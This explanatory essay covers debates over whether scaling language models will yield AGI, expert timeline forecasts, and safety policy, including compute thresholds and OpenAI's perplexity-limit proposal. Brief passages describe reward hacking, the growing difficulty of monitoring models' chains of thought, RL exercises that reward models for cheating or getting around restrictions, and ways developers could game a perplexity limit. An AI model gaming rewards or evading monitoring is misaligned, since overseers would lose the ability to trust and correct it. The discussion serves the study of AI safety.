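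AMI has shown little publicly. In September its head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The published evidence for LeCun's approach therefore still comes mostly from Meta and universities.

In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) describes the case LeCun made for the company at a conference in July. He said that language models are useful but will not reach real intelligence, and that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second. The total is about 10^14 bytes, similar to the amount of text used to train a large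 language model.

The comparison shows that video is a huge source of data, but it measures bytes rather than information, and most of what a child sees in one second was there the second before. People blind from birth receive far less data and are no less intelligent, although they still learn about the physical world through touch and movement.

LeCun has also long pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while car companies have needed vast quantities of driving data. Driverless taxis don't refute this, because his point is about learning efficiency. Chang answers such comparisons by arguing that a four-year-old may learn the word "cat" from three or four labelled photographs, but only after years of looking at things. A language model likewise learns quickly from a few examples after long preparation. When Chang showed leading models two sums in which the minus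 sign meant "add", they all answered 11 to "8 − 3".

### Sutton: imitation is not experience

Richard Sutton objects that language models learn from the wrong source. In his September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said they learn to imitate what people say, so they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. They also lack a goal in his sense, because predicting the next token does not change anything in the world.

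Patel asked whether language models were a triumph for *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton found the question interesting but did not agree that they were. He said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, which his essay had warned against. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them eventually, which would be another example of the lesson.

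Sutton wants an agent that acts, predicts the results, observes what happens and adjusts itself for as long as it exists, with no separate training stage. The best results for a similar approach are in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying any human games. But games have exact rules and can be played millions of times without risk, and no agent has started from scratch and become broadly competent in the real world.

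Supporters of scaling reply that language models already learn from experience when developers train them with reinforcement learning, and that imitation makes this possible. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, could improve only because its pretrained base sometimes got a problem right. Patel likewise told Sutton that imitation can give an agent a good starting point.

Two results from 2026 weaken Sutton's diagnosis. The new mathematical proofs did not imitate anything people had written, and GPT-6 Astra learned to predict the effects of its moves in games it had never seen. His complaint that the models stop learning after release is much harder to answer.

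### Sutskever: poor generalisation

Ilya Sutskever objected in his November 2025 interview with Patel that models generalise far worse than people do. He said a model might do brilliantly on a programming test, yet when asked to fix a bug, it could introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user pointed out the second.

Sutskever compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes the best in the field, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are a more extreme version of the first. Companies choose training exercises with the tests in mind, so scores rise faster than usefulness. Epoch AI's trial a year later is consistent with this, since benchmark scores were a poor guide to the quality of real work.

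Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, which are hundreds of millions of years old. But people also learn mathematics and programming from little practice, and evolution could not have prepared them for these. He concludes that people have a better way of learning than current AI models, which researchers could in principle find.

Sutskever was much less specific about what it is. He suggested that emotions may work as a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A model with a good value function could drop a bad line of reasoning early, which would reduce the inefficiency in reinforcement learning that Toby Ord calculated. Sutskever declined to describe his company's own ideas, so outsiders could not test them.

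The blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes Sutskever doubting that "if you just 100x the scale, everything would be transformed", but he doesn't claim that scale is useless. Some later developments count against him. OpenAI's pretraining sped up three months after the interview, and its models then became much better at unfamiliar games. But if the improvement came partly from new methods, as Pachocki's remarks suggest, Sutskever was right that research mattered again.

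### Patel and the employee who never learns

Patel's own criticism comes from trying to use the models. In a June 2025 essay, he wrote that he had spent about a hundred hours building small tools with language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and do similar jobs for his podcast. The models were passable at these jobs on the first day but never got better. He thinks people are valuable at work more because they build up context and learn from their failures than because of their raw intelligence.

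His analogy is a saxophone lesson in which a student tries once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play well on the first attempt. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes are.

Developers have mostly responded to the lack of continual learning without changing the model's parameters. Their products save notes about a user or project and load them into later conversations, accept longer inputs, and summarise histories that grow too long. At 0.7 words per token, a million-token input holds 700,000 words, perhaps a few months of one employee's messages and meetings. Supporters of scaling can argue that a model that reads all of this every time doesn't need to learn it.

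The evidence on this is mixed. Astra needed a continuous record of each game for its near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score, so memory outside the parameters can be very effective. But Claude Fable 5.1's crowded chart in Epoch AI's trial suggests that a model can have examples of a style available without having learned the style.

Other researchers have tried to change the parameters. In Titans, a design from Google, one part of the network keeps updating as the model processes text, and changes most when the text is unexpected. In SEAL, a 2025 experiment at MIT, a model wrote notes on a passage and then trained on them. When it answered questions without seeing the passage again, its score rose from about 33 to 47 percent. As it trained on more passages, though, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. This is an old problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites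 what a network learned before.

In 2025, the software company Cursor retrained its code-completion model several times a day on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The model learns from experience, but every customer gets the same new version, so it can't learn what one team likes. Training a separate model for each customer would solve this but cost more. Training one shared model on every customer's work could expose one customer's secrets to another.

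### Marcus and hybrid systems

Gary Marcus traces the models' unreliability to a weakness he found in small neural networks in the 1990s. He trained them to copy a binary number from input to output, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. People who see a few examples work out the rule and apply it to any number, but the networks usually got odd numbers wrong because they had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that networks learn patterns among their examples, whereas a rule such as "the output equals the input" needs a variable that can stand for any input.

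A neurosymbolic system supplies such variables through code or logic. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry is an example. A program of geometric rules derives everything it can from a diagram. When it gets stuck, a language model adds a new point or line, and the program tries again. In January 2024, AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, close to the average for a human gold medallist.

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose using symbols mainly in training. They would build explicit maps of the facts and rules in a field such as medicine or law, generate practice problems from them, and train small specialist models on the problems. Another small model would divide each question among the specialists. They argue that language models reason deeply only in mathematics and coding because those fields already have rigorous abstractions.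 But software can also check answers easily in those fields, which would explain the difference equally well. A map of facts would provide some abstractions and some means of checking answers automatically, so success in medicine would not show which of the two had been missing.

In July 2025 Marcus wrote that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, because they did better when they could run code. On this view, every company that connects a model to a Python interpreter or a proof checker concedes his point. He is right that companies use symbolic tools because networks alone make too many mistakes, and he deserves credit for saying so in 2020.

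But in the programme he outlined then, people would build explicit knowledge and reasoning into the system. In today's products, a general network determines when to write a program and what to put in it. Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad also favour the network. In 2024 DeepMind reached a silver-medal score with AlphaGeometry 2 and another system that used the Lean prover, after people had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, language models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores working in ordinary language, without a prover. The symbolic part was useful for about a year before it became unnecessary at that level, although Lean became important again for checking the much longer proofs of 2026.

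### Hassabis and the missing breakthroughs

Google DeepMind, run by Demis Hassabis, pursues most of these ideas at once. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes Hassabis as saying that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed" for AGI. He describes the laboratory's effort as half scaling and half innovation, and is betting that AGI will need both. In interviews he has named continual learning, better memory and long-term planning as gaps. DeepMind has also built world models such as Genie 3, released in 2025, which generates the images of a virtual world as a user moves through it. LeCun rejects this method of building world models.

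This is a sensible way to run a laboratory, but it is hard to test as a prediction. The same blog post notes that some people already felt something more was needed when GPT-4 came out, and that reasoning models and tool use have arrived since. Somebody who asked for two innovations in 2023 could say that these were the two, so anybody who asks for two more today should name them. Otherwise, they could keep asking for more no matter what is developed.

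### Replacement or absorption

As of December 2026, none of these programmes has produced a system that beats the leading language models across a wide range of tasks. Like the small ARC solvers, their systems have done better only on narrow tasks. V-JEPA 2 predicted kitchen actions better than systems built on language models, and RoboJEPA was better at grasping and lifting, but neither can do unrelated tasks such as writing an e-mail. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the alternatives have had a tiny fraction of the money and compute, but the burden of proof is still on those who expect them to replace language models.

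Researchers have also built parts of world models into language-model systems. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to a language model and got the best results of any system of its size on several tests of questions about videos. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes JEPA-VLA, which adds JEPA's video features to existing vision-language-action models. A hybrid could also have a world model at the centre that calls on a language model to produce language. Chang, who argues that the path to AGI runs "through LLMs, not around them", thinks this is unlikely to be enough, because a world model adds knowledge of how things behave but does not decide what counts as evidence or when to stop.

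If that is right, both camps will claim the result, and the rule used for harnesses helps decide between them. A notes file and a Python interpreter don't change the network or how it learns, so they fit the broad reading of "scaling alone". A JEPA encoder trained on video is harder to classify because it changes the network, but developers have attached image encoders to language models for years, and most people regard that as a refinement. Continually updating the parameters from each day's work would be a new way of learning. If AGI needs that, the new-ideas view will have been correct, even if the rest of the system is still a very large Transformer.

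## How each position sets its timeline

People who think scaling is enough can estimate when AGI will arrive from how fast compute and algorithms are improving and how much further they have to go. Those who think an idea is missing have to guess when somebody will find it. Most expert surveys collect only a date, so their results mix the two kinds of reasoning.

### What researchers say about scaling

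The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report it published in March 2025. Of the respondents, 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose AI with a physical body, so the 76 percent is probably a share of well under 475 people. Those with strong views on AGI may also have been more likely to answer.

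"Current AI approaches" could have meant several things at the time. The report's 24 main contributors worked on it from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model partway through. One respondent might have been thinking of larger pretrained models, another of reasoning models too, and a third of deep learning in general. The contributors had considered reasoning models but, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, thought that AI still lacked long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of events.

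The result therefore shows that many researchers doubted the narrow reading of "scaling alone", and probably that many doubted the broad one. It doesn't show when they expected AGI, because the wording contains no date, or how strongly they doubted scaling. Someone who gave scaling a 5 percent chance and someone who gave it 40 percent could both have answered "unlikely".

Another estimate from the same survey now looks doubtful. Almost 62 percent of those who answered the question about reasoning estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned as well as people. Four months later, language models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad without a symbolic prover.

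No large survey since then seems to have repeated the scaling question. The forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems described earlier came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the problems by 2040. These forecasts are only indirect evidence about scaling, because an expert could have expected a new kind of system to do this.

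### The dates experts give

Sarma and colleagues report two surveys of AI researchers by the project AI Impacts. Respondents in 2022 gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, the median date was 2047. But the 2023 respondents' median date for "full automation of labor" was 2116. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording.

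The most recent large survey is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It counts a system as AGI if it meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

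The institute asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so, when. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that they would, and a 50 percent chance that it would happen by 2050 if it happened at all. News reports often omit that condition. Multiplying the two probabilities gives only a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance would reach 50 percent around 2057, though this date is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

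| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
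| Metaculus users, early 2026 | Metaculus's own criteria for AGI | About 2033 |

Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, which partly explains its early date. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) lists an even easier Metaculus milestone, "weakly general AI", with a median of February 2028.

The LEAP dates may already be too late. The experts expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80 percent reliability, by 2030. If the trend in METR's time horizons continues, AI will do so in early 2027. The experts also answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs and GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But they could be wrong about software and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades, and the definition requires every occupation.

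### From compute to a date

The best-known early attempt to derive a date from scaling was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020. Cotra then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a neural network that does a similar amount.
3. Project how fast hardware will get cheaper, budgets will grow and algorithms will improve.
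4. Find the year in which somebody could afford the training run.

The report gave a median of about 2050. It mostly assumed that a network with enough compute would be generally capable, which critics of scaling dispute. Estimates of the brain's computation also differ by orders of magnitude.

How much that uncertainty matters depends on how fast compute grows. Suppose the estimate of the required compute is a million times too low. The error delays the date by six years if available compute grows tenfold a year, and by 34 years if it grows by half each year. Faster growth brings the date closer and makes it depend less on assumptions about the brain.

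Epoch AI later built a model, the Direct Approach, that bases its estimate on scaling laws instead of the brain. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI got that date by extrapolating past trends, and its staff did not present it as their overall opinion.

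Researchers at Google DeepMind updated the third step in June 2026. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly rates of growth to get the growth of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware:

1.5 (cheaper hardware) × 2.5 (more investment) × 3 (better algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year, which would be ten billionfold in a decade. Each rate is uncertain, and they also cite an estimate of sixfold for the improvement in algorithms. The limits on chips and power described earlier would mainly affect the second number. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take under different assumptions.

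| Assumption | Growth per year | Years for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve sixfold | 22.5 times | 2.2 |
| All three rates as estimated | 11.25 times | 2.9 |
| Investment stops growing | 4.5 times | 4.6 |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5 times | 17 |

Even if investment levelled off now, effective compute would keep growing quickly as long as researchers kept finding better algorithms, so a forecast date for AGI would be a few years later, not decades.

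Genewein and colleagues do not give a date for AGI, because nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs or whether any amount would be enough. They point out that if each further step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, exponential growth in compute will produce only steady progress.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues also estimated how much AI would speed up AI research. In their scenario, AI first takes over programming, then research, and each improvement brings the next one sooner. The group, now called the AI Futures Project, has published its later changes of mind in unusual detail.

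Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains a simple version of the method. The milestone is an "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The forecast needs only three guesses, and Kokotajlo's in August 2026 were:

- AI currently makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast.
- The extra speed, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months.
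- An Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of about 20 times.

The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings

4.2 doublings × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives the spring of 2028. If the last guess is wrong and the milestone needs a speed-up of 40 times, the date slips by only five months. The second guess, the doubling time, matters much more, since a doubling time of ten months would move the date to early 2030. The first guess, the speed-up in August, is also shaky because it draws partly on a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at four times, and METR's 2025 trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed-up. If the true figure was only 1.2 times, the date moves to the spring of 2029.

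The group also compares events with its original scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

In November the group moved its dates much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (roughly 2 to the power 0.8). By this measure, reality was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent.

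All six authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their calculations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

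The calculations agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several use the same figures from Anthropic or the same estimate by METR. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If the speed-up is close to 1.3 times, most of the reason for the update disappears. The forecast also assumes that faster research of the current kind will supply what today's systems lack.

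### From a missing idea to a date

Belief in a missing idea is harder to convert into a date, because it leaves no curve to extend. The usual approach is to guess how often breakthroughs come. If the chance of the necessary one is 5 percent in each year from 2027 to 2035, the chance that it comes by the end of 2035 is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

and the chance passes one-half in 2040. At 2 percent a year it would pass one-half in 2061, and at 10 percent a year in 2033.

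The historical record is consistent with very different rates of breakthroughs. In 2012, a deep neural network won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Since then, the field has arguably had two more breakthroughs, the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024, which works out to about one every six years. At that rate, if the next breakthrough completes AGI, the chance of AGI by 2035 is about 81 percent.

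Or one can start from 1956, when the field got its name. Nobody has built AGI in the 70 years since. A standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, Laplace's rule of succession, gives

9 ÷ (70 + 9 + 1) = 11%

for the next nine years. The first method assumes that any large advance will do, and supporters of scaling would say that reasoning models were an example of scaling anyway. The second treats 1960 as equivalent to 2026, when the field has vastly more researchers and computers. Neither is convincing, yet one gives a chance seven times as high as the other.

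The number of missing ideas matters just as much. Demis Hassabis has said that AGI may need one or two. If the chance of finding one is 5 percent a year, the probability of AGI by 2035 is 37 percent if it needs one idea and 7 percent if it needs two. Breakthroughs also take time to develop. Three years passed between the Transformer and GPT-3, and a similar delay would lower the one-idea probability from 37 percent to 26.

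AI's help with research, however, makes an earlier breakthrough more likely. If it doubled the yearly chance of a breakthrough to 10 percent, the probability by 2035 would rise to 61 percent. A critic of scaling who accepts METR's estimate therefore has some reason to expect AGI sooner, even if they still hold the same view of what today's systems lack. The critic could answer that faster programming and experiments don't produce new ideas, and that the models in Epoch AI's trial mostly reused old ones.

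### Combining the two

Few people are certain about scaling, so a sensible forecast mixes both kinds of reasoning. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that if scaling is enough, the chance of AGI by 2035 is 80 percent, and that if it isn't, AGI has to wait for a breakthrough. For someone who thinks that scaling is enough with probability c, and that the breakthrough has a 5 percent chance each year, the overall chance is

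c × 80% + (1 − c) × 37%

The middle column of the table uses this formula, and the other two change the rate of breakthroughs.

| Belief that scaling is enough | Breakthrough chance of 2% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 41% | 63% |
| 50% | 48% | 58% | 71% |
| 90% | 74% | 76% | 78% |

If the chance of a research breakthrough is 5 percent a year, a firm sceptic and a firm believer differ by 35 percentage points on the probability of AGI, although they disagree almost completely about scaling. At 10 percent a year, they differ by only 15 points. The rate of breakthroughs hardly affects the believer's timeline, but it affects the sceptic's more than anything else does. A sceptic who is optimistic about research expects AGI sooner than an undecided person who is pessimistic about it.

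Readers therefore can't infer much about someone's view of scaling from a date alone. The mixture is also a simplification because it keeps the two routes separate. In practice, more compute lets researchers try more ideas, so rapid scaling could bring the breakthrough sooner even if scaling is not enough by itself.

### Three groups of forecasters

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three groups. "Scaling maximalists" expect larger versions of current systems, along with AI's help in research, to produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" accept deep learning as a foundation but think AGI needs more than scaling. Some expect targeted improvements to be enough by the 2030s or 2040s, while others expect a more radical change that could take until the 2050s or later.

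The third group, "economic skeptics", may hold any view about the technology, but they doubt it will change the economy quickly, because companies have to reorganise, regulators have to approve new uses, and physical work needs robots. American factories took decades to become much more productive with electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release, but using a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a company around one.

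Some experts who doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI still give fairly short timelines. Yann LeCun, one of the harshest critics of language models, said in 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though he warned that it could take much longer. Hassabis, who expects to need new ideas, said in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. In the interview where he announced an age of research, Ilya Sutskever gave a range of 5 to 20 years. All three estimates allow for AGI well before 2050, the median LEAP expert's date. The three are very confident that the field can find a new method, and LeCun and Sutskever run companies that depend on finding one.

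People can also believe in scaling and still expect its effects to come slowly. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which put powerful AI as early as 2026, discusses at length what would slow its effects, such as the pace of experiments, scarce data and laws. He still expected very fast progress by historical standards. Someone more sceptical about the economic effects could accept his date and expect little change in employment for another 15 years. Sarma and colleagues make the same point with an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045, and both predictions could be right.

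### Who has moved since 2020

Most forecasts of AGI have moved earlier. Metaculus's median date went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Cotra's original date is now among the later ones, and Sarma and colleagues report that her type of model gives a date around 2030 with newer data.

Two members of the AI Futures Project have left the clearest record of changing their minds in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI:

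| When | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 |

The early figures are partly reconstructions. Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast from 2050 to around 2030 during 2020, the year GPT-3 was released, and moved it earlier again when he joined OpenAI in 2022. Lifland moved his forecast earlier that July because he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He had previously kept his dates late on purpose because he thought people interested in AI safety tend to expect AGI too soon.

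In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts to later dates. Kokotajlo wrote that the slowdown in pretraining had probably shaped his intuitions. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. In 2026, both moved their forecasts to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and November's update brought the group's dates closer again. Their forecasts have followed the results of the test cases fairly quickly, including the disappointing ones. A critic could call this overreacting to news, since the January 2026 dates lasted only a few months.

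The LEAP panel's views have changed much less. Its members rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

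Critics of scaling have published fewer dates, so it is harder to tell how far their timelines have shifted. Habit may also explain some of the apparent stability in experts' timelines. Sarma and colleagues describe a pattern, found in a small set of historical predictions, in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they make the forecast. The AI Impacts respondents of 2023 and the LEAP experts of 2026 both gave a median of 24 years. Metaculus users broke the pattern, putting AGI 50 years away in 2020 and seven years away in 2026.

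## How each position sets its safety priorities

Safety researchers have to guess what kind of system will be dangerous and when it will arrive. If scaling is enough, the dangerous systems will closely resemble today's models, so researchers can start studying them now. If AGI needs a new idea, some of that work may be useless by the time the idea comes. Both conclusions depend on further assumptions, and people who agree about scaling often disagree sharply about safety.

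### Prosaic alignment

In November 2016, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, argued for working on existing methods. He called a system "prosaic AGI" if it could do what people do without revealing anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Prosaic AI alignment is the problem of getting such a system to act as people want.

Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10 percent. He thought this was enough, partly because researchers already knew roughly how to train such a system and could begin testing ideas. He also guessed that an hour of safety research was worth perhaps ten times as much if AGI came within 15 years, and AGI that came so soon would more likely be prosaic. Suppose the chance of prosaic AGI within 15 years is 10 percent, and otherwise AGI comes later by another route. The value of an hour's work on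 each is then

prosaic AGI, soon: 10% × 10 = 1.0

another kind, later: 90% × 1 = 0.9

On these numbers, someone 90 percent sure scaling will fail should still slightly prefer to work on present methods. The factor of ten was a guess, and the comparison assumes that both kinds of research are equally likely to succeed.

Five months earlier, Christiano had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which took a similar approach. It listed five practical problems that cause accidents in machine learning systems. Two of them, harmful side effects and reward hacking, come from giving a system the wrong objective. In reward hacking, a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

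Some researchers at the time thought that nobody could align prosaic AGI without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that if they were right, it was important to find out early, because developers would then have to agree not to build it.

His approach favours experiments on current models and suits the safety frameworks that AI companies have adopted. Under these frameworks, a company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests new models for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has any of them. This works best if abilities develop gradually enough for the tests to catch them in time.

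But a future model can share today's architecture and still behave differently. OpenAI's researchers, for example, expect that monitoring language models by reading their chains of thought will become harder. So even if scaling is enough, safety methods that work now may not work on the systems that matter most.

### Laws that count computation

Some laws apply extra scrutiny to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26. Developers above it must report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework.

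DeepSeek's R1 shows how much such a threshold can miss. Its base model uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the European threshold. Reinforcement learning added very little. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6 more. If the 5.3 million attempts behind R1-Zero averaged 10,000 tokens, they came to 53 billion tokens and

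8 × 37 billion × 53 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 operations

This extra half a percent of compute raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics exam fivefold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which was much worse at mathematics, used enough compute to exceed the European threshold.

California's law counts reinforcement learning towards its total, but that makes little difference when such a small amount has such a large effect. Neither threshold counts inference compute, so a model's training total is the same whether one copy is run or 10,000, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents. Better algorithms also weaken fixed thresholds. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then in about two years a developer can match today's 10^26-operation model with 10^25 operations.

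A compute threshold is still a useful first filter, because developers can estimate a model's training compute before they train it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit closer to ability. Perplexity is the exponential of loss:

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. OpenAI's loss figures convert to a perplexity of about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and about 2.0 for the level at which the company expects further transformative abilities.

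Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), companies would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims.

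Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

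One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. Falling perplexity may also be a warning sign that developers are losing a way to monitor their models, since models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning.

But nobody knows at which number models become dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Companies would have to set the limit cautiously or learn it from models that had already passed it.

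### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
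|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also warned that companies could easily game the measure by changing the training so that a model's loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it has infinite perplexity because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

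A less obvious trick would also work. Suppose a developer teaches a model with a loss of 0.70 to give one token in every thousand a probability of e^−100. Each of those tokens has a loss of 100, which raises the average by about 0.1, to 0.80. The model now meets a requirement that loss stay above 0.76, but it is hardly any weaker. Larsen and colleagues think that auditors who could read the training code and data would catch the crude tricks, but that it may be unclear whether some changes, such as a new tokenizer, count as cheating.

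Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. "That may be a more dangerous path," he wrote, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A badly designed reinforcement learning exercise can reward a model for cheating or getting around restrictions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training exercises and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

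This objection is the most important of the three because a limit could make AI less safe. But it applies mainly to a limit on pretraining alone, and Pachocki had also called for other measurements. Larsen and colleagues note that he had listed progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies as challenges for his proposal. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief reports that he also raised using independent testers and evaluators working inside the companies, neither of which appears in OpenAI's two essays.

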